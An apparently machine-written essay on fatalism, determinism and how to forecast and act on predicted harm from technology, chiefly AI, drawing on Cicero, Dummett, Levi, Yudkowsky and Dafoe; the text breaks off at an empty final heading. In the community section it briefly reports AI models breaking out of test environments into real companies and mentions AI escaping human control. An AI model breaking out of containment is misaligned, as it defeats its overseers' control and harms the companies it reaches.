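# Fatalism and Deliberate Action When a Technology Is Predicted to Do Harm

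## The choice facing someone who foresees harm from a technology

After years of work on a technology, a researcher concludes that it will probably do great harm and has to decide what to do. The researcher can publish the analysis and leave others to act on it, or try to persuade governments, companies or the public to stop or slow the work. Another option is to propose a remedy, such as a safer design or a treaty. The researcher can also stop working on the technology, or carry on as before.

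People can combine these options, within limits. Someone who resigns is free to campaign but loses access to the evidence inside the laboratory. Colleagues may then read every later analysis by a campaigner as advocacy. An outsider who keeps quiet only fails to help, but a developer who keeps quiet and keeps building adds to the harm if the prediction is right.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives a first-hand account of this choice. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later in the decade began to doubt that the work was wise. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking his own book on neural networks offline as a symbolic act. These options seemed reflexive to him because he had not yet examined the underlying questions, so he wrote a long essay about those questions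 instead.

People who agree that a danger is serious can still disagree about what to do next. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger said Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger was still at the company, leading its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

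### Fatalism, determinism and defeatism

Some of that disagreement is about what anyone can still change. People arguing about this often confuse four words.

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, so trying to change it is pointless. Hugh Rice notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* that in everyday speech the word usually refers to an attitude of resignation before events that seem inevitable. Philosophers more often mean the thesis that nobody can do anything except what they actually do, and they have argued for it from the laws of logic and from God's foreknowledge. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, records another sense, closer to the one that matters for technology, in which human choice and action have no influence on the future. Craig finds this view barely coherent on its face and suspects that it may express little more than resignation.

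Craig's suspicion has some force in the case of technology. Unlike an asteroid, which can arrive whatever anyone does, a technology depends on people to fund, design, build and buy it, and it would not come if they all stopped. So a person who sounds fatalistic about a technology often means only that it will come whatever they do, or whatever any one company or country does. This weaker claim may well be true, but it leaves open whether many people acting together could stop the technology.

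Calling a threat fated rather than open changes which reactions make sense. Conee writes in *Fatalism* that people worry about a threat that is still open, but try to resign themselves to one that is fated. Someone who mistakes an open threat for a fated one gives up the worry that might have led to action.

Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix every event, including human choices. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it more precisely as the view that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix the way things go thereafter. Choices can still have effects if determinism is true. In Hoefer's example, Ted sees that a football game is on, feels a bit thirsty and goes to the fridge for a beer. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Ted gets the beer, but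 only by entailing everything else about the later world, including his thirst and his decision.

Determinism is also different from predictability. A deterministic world could still be impossible for any finite forecaster to predict, since tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. A world with real chance in it could contain parts that anyone can predict. So whether determinism is true gives a forecaster no reason to be more or less confident.

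Technological determinism is the historical claim that technology develops along a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society has some influence but technical momentum has more. Against both, Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Critics use the label more often than believers do, but *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) openly defends such a view and welcomes the future it predicts.

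A person can accept technological determinism and reject determinism, or the reverse. Atoms might behave randomly while competition still leads every society to build the same machines. Or the laws of physics might be deterministic, and a technology might still exist only because of one close committee vote.

Defeatism is giving up because success looks very unlikely, though not impossible. It is easy to mistake for fatalism, so it helps to hear the views side by side. Take superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work:

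- A fatalist would say: "It will ruin us whatever anybody does, so there is no point in trying to stop it."
- A determinist would say: "Earlier causes fix whether it ruins us, and they do so partly through what we decide to do."
- A defeatist would say: "We could still stop it, but we almost certainly won't, so I have given up."

The fatalist and the defeatist may act the same way, but they need different answers. The defeatist has estimated that success is unlikely. A better plan might change that estimate, and even if it doesn't, the defeatist might decide that the stakes justify trying anyway. No plan will interest the fatalist, who believes that nothing anyone does can change the outcome, and plans matter only if that belief is wrong.

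### Three kinds of forecast

A prediction of harm depends on an assumption about how people will respond to it, and forecasters do not always state that assumption. A baseline forecast describes what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent the harm. A conditional forecast gives the likelihood of an outcome if somebody takes a given action. An unconditional forecast gives the overall likelihood of the outcome, taking into account the forecaster's guess about what people will do.

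Suppose an engineer inspects an old dam. She might report a baseline forecast that it will probably fail within ten years if the owner leaves it alone, and a conditional forecast that it is very unlikely to fail if the owner adds a new spillway. Her private, unconditional forecast might be that the dam will not fail, because this owner usually pays for repairs. All three can be correct, and a newspaper that printed only the first would make her seem much more pessimistic than she is.

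Some forecasts about AI also leave out how society might respond. Nielsen guesses that superintelligence is most likely one to three decades away "absent strong action or disaster", a condition that makes this a baseline forecast. Jedlička discusses a starker case, a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama of AI improving itself, which assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička objects that events are unlikely to go this way because societies react to technologies. That is a fair objection to an unconditional forecast, but a baseline forecast leaves out those reactions on purpose. The objection to a baseline forecast should be that readers may not notice the omission.

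Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at "greater than 10 percent". He named no action or policy assumption, so the figure is most naturally read as an unconditional estimate that already includes an unstated guess about whether companies and governments will change course. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to human extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Researchers gave a higher number for the narrower question, which suggests that the wording of such questions matters a good deal.

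Deciding what to do requires at least two conditional forecasts, one for acting and one for holding back, which these numbers do not provide. The difference between the two forecasts is the reason to act.

### Two questions that people run together

Someone who foresees harm from a technology faces the factual question of whether anyone can change the outcome and the moral question of what they owe to everyone else. Answering one does not settle the other.

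Even the factual question of whether something is inevitable is unclear without a time span and a specific outcome. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the belief that superintelligence is bound to come, points out that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, and suggests specifying a number of years. The outcome matters because many people who work on AI safety are technological determinists who think superintelligence will certainly arrive, but they are not fatalists about the harm, since they think its worst effects are avoidable.

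People most often confuse the two questions by using the factual answer as an excuse. In a reply to Barnett and his co-authors, the Cosmos Institute objects that belief in inevitability is used to excuse people who speed up a harmful technology. Inevitability alone does not remove fault. Someone who robs a house tonight is still at fault, even if another burglar would have robbed it tomorrow. People also make the opposite mistake when they hear someone describe a danger without offering a remedy and conclude that the speaker thinks no remedy exists or does not care.

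People have held all four combinations of answers. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and said he had no hope of a better outcome. Asked why he still did the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. The German writer Oswald Spengler also thought the end was coming. A scholarly chapter, *Oswald Spengler*, describes his *Man and Technics* (1931) as a reflection on technology from the earliest times to the predicted end of the West. Yet Spengler told his readers that they had a duty to stay at their posts without hope of rescue, like a Roman sentry at Pompeii. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Problem, No Solution Taboo?*, defends describing a future that others may want to prevent while leaving the remedy to them. *On Inevitability*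 takes the most demanding position, that if superintelligence would lead to ruin, people must prevent anyone from building it.

| | The predictor need not go beyond description | The predictor owes more than a description |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can prevent the harm** | Hinton in 2015: expects abuse of AI, sees no hope, continues the research | Spengler in 1931: the end is certain, and the duty is to hold one's post |
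| **People can prevent the harm** | Hanson: a clear description helps those who want to solve the problem | *On Inevitability*: people must stop the construction of superintelligence |

The placings are rough. Hinton's "hopeless" may have expressed defeatism rather than fatalism, and he never said that he owed nobody anything; he just went on working. The line between the columns is also unclear. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) portrayed Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* examines how advanced AI might escape human control, as mapping possibilities rather than arguing for a position, but the reporter sensed an argument taking shape in his work.

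People also change how they respond to the harm they foresee. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, and The New Yorker's *ARE WE DOOMED* (2024) described him as having become a public authority on the threats from AI. When someone asked him how well safeguards would work, he answered, "My advice is to be seventy-six." He had clearly changed his mind about what to do with his foresight, but it is harder to say whether he had become more hopeful. This is some evidence that how to act and how hopeful to be are separate questions.

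### Why the choice reaches beyond individuals

Individual researchers make this choice for their own careers, but a research community also makes it for many people at once when its funders and conferences decide whether money and attention should go to forecasting, remedies or campaigns.

AI researchers have changed how they respond to predictions of harm from AI. At an early meeting at Asilomar in California, a panel on long-term questions concluded that nobody could evaluate the dangers without more technical work, and that near-term concerns deserved the attention. Bart Selman, who co-organised the panel, later told The New Yorker that the mood was one of academic interest in something that was not going to happen. Over the next few years, deep learning began to solve problems that researchers had expected to take decades, and the forecast changed. In 2015, the physicist Max Tegmark hosted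 a meeting in Puerto Rico that ended in an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk pledged ten million dollars in grants for work on AI safety. The employees' letter of July 2026 goes further, towards deliberately slowing the technology.

Beliefs about what is inevitable can narrow these choices before anyone debates them. *On Inevitability* claims that a typical AI safety organisation announces that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years, promises to make the arrival go well, and never considers stopping it. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) makes a similar complaint about computing research, that those who accept that AI will shape the future limit themselves to moderating or delaying its harms. Both are critics' diagnoses, and neither includes a count of how many organisations or researchers fit the description. Some organisations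 may work on technical safety simply because their staff are good at it.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on the harms AI does now. The paper concludes that each camp treats the course of the technology as predetermined and so narrows the range of policies that seem possible. One text per camp is weak evidence, and two of the three fit the conclusion badly. The paper itself reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for international action to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and that the Distributed AI Research Institute holds that people may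 refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible.

A community must also decide when to put effort into preventing the harm. In a 2019 conversation with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson advised against putting much effort into AI risk yet, because he expected people to know more later and to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. By September 2026, AI models from more than one developer had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Those incidents look a good deal like the signs he expected.

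### The order of the decisions

Someone who foresees harm from a technology must first ask what the prediction leaves open to choice, because if it leaves nothing open, there is little else to decide. The next question is whether anyone can stop or steer the technology. If someone can, the predictor must decide whether to describe the bad future before trying to prevent it, and whether describing it fulfills their duty or they must also propose a response. Publishing a prediction can change the events it describes, and the predictor must choose whether to present the catastrophe as certain or avoidable. Even when a warning persuades people, someone still has to turn it into a proposal that a named actor could carry out. Scientists who foresaw harm in the past faced many of these choices, and their record is relevant to how a research community should divide its effort between describing a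 dangerous course and averting it, which no individual can decide alone.

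## Working out what a prediction leaves open to choice

Greek philosophers had a name for the reasoning that leads from a fixed future to doing nothing. They called it the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, in *De Fato* (1942 translation), applies it to a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
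2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by starting from the claim that "you will recover" has always been true or has always been false. Someone who has never thought about fate might easily agree to that claim.

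The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought that everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer to the argument that calling a doctor is pointless if your recovery is fated. He accepted that some facts are simple. If Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But other facts depend on further facts. If Laius is going to have a son, he will have to sleep with a woman, and if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will need an opponent. Recovery can be like this too. If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to call the doctor, so it is false that you will recover whether or not you call one.

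This reply defeats the argument without showing that doctors help. Some illnesses run the same course with or without treatment, and the patient needs medical knowledge to find out which kind she has. People who use the idle argument about a technology skip the equivalent step of finding out whether the harm depends on what anyone does.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought this reply was careless and attacked fate itself. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power, and since something is in our power, not everything happens by fate. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this argument, because choices can have effects whether or not determinism is true.

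### The step that fails

Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) examines a version of the fatalist argument that was popular in London during the bombing. As you set off for the shelter after the siren sounds, a fatalist tells you that either a bomb will kill you or it won't. If it will, your precautions won't work, and if it won't, you don't need them. The fatalist concludes that there is no point in taking any.

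The fatalist is right that if a bomb is going to kill you, any precautions you take will fail. His mistake is in the case where no bomb will kill you. From "no bomb will kill you", he infers "if you take no precautions, no bomb will kill you", and from that he infers that your precautions do nothing to save you. Dummett allows the first inference but rejects the second.

We have to read "if" very weakly to allow the first move. Logicians often count "if A, then B" as true unless A is true and B is false. Suppose you go to the shelter and survive. On this reading, "if you stay in the street, no bomb will kill you" is true because you don't stay in the street. But "if you stay in the street, a bomb will kill you" is true for the same reason. Both are true, so the first cannot show that the shelter made no difference.

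"If" also has a stronger sense, which concerns what would have happened if you had stayed in the street. The fatalist's second move works in this sense, but the first one now fails, because the shelter may be the only reason you will survive. Dummett prefers not to rely on the stronger sense, which he considers notoriously hard to explain. In either sense, the fatalist fails to show that what will happen would have happened whatever you did.

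Some philosophers try to stop the argument earlier by denying that statements about the future are already true or false. Epicurus did this, and Cicero said he would rather agree with him than accept that fate causes everything. But the denial doesn't help much because, as Dummett notes, the fatalist can start instead from the claim that "a bomb will kill you" will become either true or false, and then argue as before.

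The same argument can be made about any technology. Applied to AI, the argument is that either AI will ruin us, in which case work on safety will fail, or it won't, in which case the work is unnecessary. An optimist who uses this argument to dismiss precautions makes the same mistake as a fatalist.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Chrysippus's reply leaves the patient with a puzzle. If somebody could also predict her call to the doctor, she might try to predict it herself, and then it is unclear what she has left to decide.

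Isaac Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that someone who is still deciding what to do cannot coherently assign probabilities to what she will do. Suppose she is choosing between red and white wine, and by her own standards the red is clearly better. As Alan Hájek reconstructs the argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, assigning probabilities to her own choices would commit her to being certain that she will choose rationally, and therefore that she won't choose the white. But Levi counts an option as available only if she still regards it as a serious possibility, so the red would be the only option left. The principles of rational choice, which are supposed to rule out bad options, would then have nothing to rule out. To preserve the role of these principles, Levi denies that she can assign probabilities to her choices while deliberating.

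Hájek objects to almost every step. Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, since they have plenty of evidence that they sometimes don't. Even someone certain that she will choose rationally might not yet know which choice is rational, which is why she is deliberating. And she can be quite sure that she won't choose the white wine and still be able to choose it.

Levi's view also has odd consequences. Suppose you are choosing between job offers from two universities, and one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. You would naturally think you were more likely to take that job, even before deciding. Or suppose you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. On Levi's view, as Hájek points out, you could not assign any probability to her worrying until you had decided where to go. By the same reasoning, a government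 still debating a treaty could not forecast anything that depended on the treaty.

Wolfgang Spohn also thinks that people should not assign probabilities to their own choices, but he gives a better reason. To choose well, you need to know what would follow from each option and how much you would like it. You don't also need the probability that you will choose it. Hájek replies that some theories of decision do use such probabilities, and that people would have other uses for them even if none did, since probability is our best way of expressing uncertainty. It seems to me that Spohn is right that people usually don't need these probabilities in order to choose, and that Hájek is right that they can reasonably assign them anyway.

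People can assign a probability to what they will do without letting it influence their decision. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the view Hájek attacks as the claim that people who are deliberating should ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Such evidence is most troubling when it is discouraging.

In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), Berislav Marušić considers someone who decides to quit smoking. She has read that most ex-smokers tried several times, often eight to ten, before they quit for good, and she has no reason to think she is different. Believing she will succeed would go against the evidence, but if she believes she will probably fail, her decision hardly seems serious, and it is not clear why she should move her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section.

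Marušić answers that she may believe she will quit, provided that she has good reason to quit and that quitting is up to her. On his account, something is up to you if the only way you could fail is by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to you in this sense, but getting into Yale Law School isn't, because an applicant can try as hard as possible and still lose to better candidates. When something is up to you, he thinks you should settle whether you will do it by deciding, not by predicting it as your doctor would.

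Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, compare two uncertainties with the same odds. In their example, you want to run a marathon. You have an 80 percent chance of getting a place through a lottery and, if you get one, an 80 percent chance of running. A bookmaker would treat the two alike, but you can't. You can decide to run if you get a place, but it makes no sense to decide to run if you run. They think you should respond to the difficulty by asking whether the race is worth the effort, training hard and perhaps paying for a training group. But if you merely predict whether you will run, they think you evade responsibility for something that is yours to decide.

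Choosing a training group because it makes finishing more likely seems to require something like a prediction. Someone could also seriously decide to run while only hoping to finish, and so would not need to believe, against the evidence, that they will. But the paper is right that evidence of likely failure should affect how you plan and does not by itself give you a reason to quit.

### When a group predicts its own failure

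Suppose that eleven companies could make a technology much safer by all pausing work on it, but they expect any agreement to collapse. Marušić wrote his test for individuals, but it can also be applied to the group. The joint pause is up to the eleven companies together, because they can fail only if some of them stop trying, but it is not up to any one company, which could keep its promise while the others break theirs. So each company should estimate what the other ten will do, as the runner estimates the lottery, and decide what it will do itself. A company makes a mistake if it hears that the agreement will probably fail and concludes that its own part is not up to it.

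A group can be likely to fail even when each member is likely to succeed. If eleven companies make an agreement and each independently has a 0.9 chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.9^11, or about 0.31. If one company makes certain that it will comply, the chance rises to about 0.35. If all eleven raise their individual chances to 0.97, it rises to about 0.72. Real companies watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and one broken promise could lead to several more.

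The companies can make this forecast while they are still deciding. Hájek finds Levi's view especially implausible for groups, which we often describe as having beliefs and making decisions although they have no inner experience of either. For example, a committee can record a probability of 0.31 in its minutes and then discuss how to raise it.

Marušić's advice to believe in success is less helpful to a group than to a smoker, who depends only on his own will. Each of the eleven companies also depends on the other ten, and if they all simply trusted that the pause would hold, any one of them could easily cheat. They would do better to ask who is likely to break the agreement and why, and then arrange inspections or penalties.

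### Which numbers a forecaster must publish

Round the companies' chance of pausing together to 0.3. Suppose the technology has a 0.75 probability of causing great harm if they don't pause, and 0.25 if they do. To get the unconditional forecast, we weight each of these by how likely it is to apply:

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.60

Suppose instead that the technology has already spread so far that the probability of harm is 0.60 with or without a pause. The unconditional forecast is still 0.60. A pause could even make harm more likely, perhaps because less careful developers would take over. If the probability of harm is 0.51 without a pause and 0.81 with one, the unconditional forecast is again 0.60.

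| | A pause helps | A pause changes nothing | A pause backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm without a pause | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Probability of harm with a pause | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Probability of a pause | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unconditional forecast of harm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change in the probability of harm from pausing | −0.50 | 0 | +0.30 |

A reader who sees only the 0.60 cannot tell whether to campaign for a pause, ignore the idea, or oppose it. Fatalism is reasonable only in the middle column, and there only about this one action.

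The 0.60 also depends on a guess about what the companies will do. Another forecaster might agree about the technology but put the chance of a pause at 0.8. Her unconditional forecast would be 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. The two forecasters disagree only about the companies, but anyone who compared 0.60 with 0.35 would think they disagreed about how dangerous the technology is.

So a forecaster must publish both conditional forecasts, here 0.75 and 0.25, and say which action by which actor they refer to. If she also gives an unconditional forecast, she should publish the 0.3 probability she used to calculate it. Readers can calculate the 0.60 from those three numbers, but they can't work backwards from it. The companies mainly need the conditional forecasts, for Spohn's reason. A hospital that can't influence the companies but must prepare for the harm needs the 0.60. The 0.3 may well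 change once the companies read the forecast. This advice conflicts with that of the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who would present the catastrophe as a fixed future so that people take it seriously enough to prevent it.

Forecasters can also get the conditional forecasts wrong by taking them directly from past cases. People who have just called a doctor are more likely to die within a month than people who haven't, because they are more likely to be ill, not because calling a doctor is dangerous. In the same way, if governments mostly restrict technologies that already look very dangerous, restrictions will seem to do less good than they do. The companies need to know how likely the harm would be if they paused with everything else about their situation as it is now.

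For a single company, the two conditional forecasts are much closer together. Making its own compliance certain raises the chance of a full pause by about 0.035. A full pause lowers the probability of harm by 0.5, so the company lowers it by slightly less than 0.02. Complying could still be well worthwhile if the harm is large enough, but someone who sees such a small number might understandably give up.

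### Acting on very small chances

On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about much worse odds than these in a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was partly a joke, but the argument was serious. Yudkowsky thought that people would almost certainly fail to align superintelligent AI and that everyone would die as a result. He was much more pessimistic than most people working full-time on the problem. He wrote that doubling such a low chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and that it is hard to stay motivated by that. He suggested that people aim instead to increase humanity's log odds of survival, and called each increase a gain in dignity.

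The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On a logarithmic scale, a project that doubles the odds adds one unit, or bit, however low the odds were to begin with. If the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, the odds are 1 to 999, and doubling them raises the chance to just under 0.2 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them raises the chance to about 67 percent.

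Each bit doubles the odds of survival, so ten bits would turn odds of 1 to 999 into 1,024 to 999, a chance of about 51 percent. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean survival, but he expected only a handful of useful projects, along with more bad news.

Thinking in log odds may help people keep going, but they can see a reason to act without it. If eight billion people would otherwise die, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives on average. The "0%" in Yudkowsky's phrase is a rounded figure.

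Log odds can also lead to bad choices if you don't know how bad the situation is. Suppose you think the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 50 percent. One project would add two bits, but only if the true figure is 0.1 percent. Another would add one bit, but only if it is 50 percent. The first project adds more bits on average, 1 against 0.5. But it raises your overall chance of survival by only about 0.15 percentage points, while the second raises it by more than 8. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by writing that effort matters more when the chance is closer to the middle.

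Other objections concern the name. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that log odds are the right thing to maximise. But he finds "dying with dignity" depressing and doubts that it would help him maximise them. His alternative comes from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. Other readers thought the phrase meant giving up. Yudkowsky had rejected that reading and said that fighting a little longer earned a little more dignity, though he also wrote that he was now trying a little less hard. People usually talk about dying with dignity when someone has accepted death, so the misunderstanding was predictable.

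Yudkowsky's post describes a danger of playing to your outs. People may assume that some unlikely scheme will work because everyone is doomed otherwise, and then do the same with the next piece of bad news. After five independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, they are planning for a situation with about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being real. Unlike card players, who know which cards are in the deck, they also may not know which good outcomes are possible.

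It also matters which plan the low odds refer to. Yudkowsky largely despaired of the technical problem of alignment being solved in time. MIRI later wrote that it would probably come to prioritize policy and communications over research. People who think a technical solution is nearly hopeless can still try to stop anyone from building the technology, and they need a separate estimate of whether that would work.

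## Testing the claim that a technology cannot be stopped

People who think that nobody can stop a technology may believe any of four things about it:

- Invention: somebody will build it.
- Adoption: every society, or nearly every society, will use it.
- Date: it will arrive by a certain time.
- Form: it will arrive in a certain version, and no safer version will replace it.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Physicists in several countries realised soon after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 that an atomic bomb might be possible, so someone would very likely have built one eventually. But predictions that nearly everyone would adopt it were wrong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do.

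The claim that matters most depends on the harm. If a single superintelligent AI could kill everyone, people would have to prevent its invention. If the harm grows with use, as with exhaust fumes, limiting adoption would prevent much of it.

### Inventions that more than one person made

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later studied a much longer list. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the company Mechanize to automate the whole economy, rely heavily on cases of this kind. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones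 on the same day.

These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary. If Bell had died young, people would still have had telephones, and probably just as soon. But they don't show that society had no choice. Hall and Héroult both needed generators that could supply a strong current, and both hoped to sell cheap aluminium. Without the generators or the market, both would probably have failed.

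A list of inventions that people made more than once also leaves out inventions that people could have made but didn't. Simonton argued that chance explains much of the pattern, and a simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose that over ten years each possible invention has one successful inventor on average, and that inventors succeed independently and at random. The chance that nobody makes a given invention is then e^−1, or 37 percent. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also 37 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 26 percent. A historian would find that about 42 percent of the inventions that exist had more than one inventor, and might well conclude that they were bound to happen, even though more than a third of the possible inventions were never made.

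Most of the missing inventions would be made later. If nothing changes, the chance that nobody has made a given invention after fifty years is e^−5, or less than 1 percent. But if restrictions cut the rate of success to a tenth, the chance is e^−0.5, or 61 percent. So restrictions can make an invention more likely than not to stay unmade for fifty years, even if it would almost certainly be made in that time without them.

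A technology can also be delayed without any restrictions on it. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930 but did not run one until 1937, partly because the British Air Ministry took little interest. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

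For AI, Barnett and colleagues point to a much shorter gap. They infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, disputes that the date was fixed. He notes that Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models, and that donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start. He thinks these choices brought advanced AI decades closer.

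Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to think the gap was less flexible than that. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that some ideas in AI were of little use until computing became cheap enough, and that once it is very cheap, any doctoral student can find them by experiment. If he is right, the date depends mostly on the price and supply of computing power, which governments could still restrict.

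### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues also compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who reached them in 1519. The two societies had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem, and that societies tend to find it.

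People who say a technology cannot be stopped describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the idea of a "tech tree" to a 1980 board game, *Civilization*. It also repeats a story that Sid Meier, who made the later video game, put his version together after cursory research and meant to replace it with a real one. Some of the dependencies are real. Nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses, but knowing how to grind lenses doesn't guarantee that anyone will make a telescope.

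Whole civilisations did without wheeled transport, although Barnett and colleagues give the wheel as an example of convergence. People in Mesoamerica put wheels only on toys, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts.

A determinist could reply that these societies were not advanced enough to count. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, objects that if we count only societies with writing, roads and monuments as technological civilisations, then all of them developed these things by definition. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant society without writing. Judging ancient technology by what is still standing also favours stone buildings over wooden ones. In the second century, the Kushan people built wooden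 towers hundreds of feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning strikes burned them down completely.

Barnett and colleagues could also point out that the Spanish did bring carts to Mexico. The Aztecs had managed without carts until a society with different technology conquered them.

### How competition forces a choice

Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and tried to explain why societies adopt technologies that they might prefer to do without. A well-known argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it’s military–economic competition that forces us through". His explanation has four steps:

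1. A new technology becomes available, and at first each society can use it or ignore it.
2. One society uses it in a way that makes it richer or stronger in war.
3. That society gains wealth, territory or influence at the expense of societies that ignored the technology.
4. The others adopt it too, or keep losing resources until they can no longer live as they chose.

Leaders who foresee this may adopt the technology before anyone threatens them. Dafoe compares them to engineers who test a wing in a wind tunnel to find a bad design without crashing a plane. Such foresight may be why historians who study individual decisions closely seldom notice the effect of competition. They find people who believe in progress or national greatness, and few who are fighting for survival at that moment.

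Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan kept largely to itself for more than two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannons. A revolution followed within fifteen years, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, since many villagers kept guns to hunt and to scare animals off their crops. But the threat from Perry's ships did mean that Japan could no longer ignore Western industry.

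The same example shows some limits of the mechanism. Japan held out for so long partly because it was an island that few rivals could easily attack. Competition can force a society to adopt a technology only if the technology gives a large advantage and rivals are close enough to use it. Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened in modern times, although governments still act out of fear of losing ground to an adversary. His theory is about large groups over long periods, so it does not help predict whether one company will release a product next year.

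The pressure also begins only when somebody uses the technology, or when governments fear that somebody soon will. If nobody builds it, no society has gained an advantage that the others must match. So Dafoe's mechanism is a better argument that a technology's adoption cannot be stopped than that its invention cannot be.

Competition does not favour technologies that are good for people, either. Dafoe notes that farming societies spread even though farming probably made the typical person's health worse for thousands of years. His thesis also allows that a society can beat its rivals and then fail because it ruins its environment. Competition could therefore push every country towards a technology that destroys them all. Barnett and colleagues write that we should be glad of full automation, but the forces they think make it inevitable are no reason to expect it to go well.

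Critics of determinism argue that calling a technology inevitable discourages people from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that reformers should not start with "a naive model of what’s possible". He says their efforts will meet equal resistance in some places, so they should work where they can have a lasting effect. That is good advice, but people can also overestimate the resistance. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any economic pressure as unlimited, when it is often weak. Someone who makes that mistake may miss a chance to regulate a technology that governments could have controlled.

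### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

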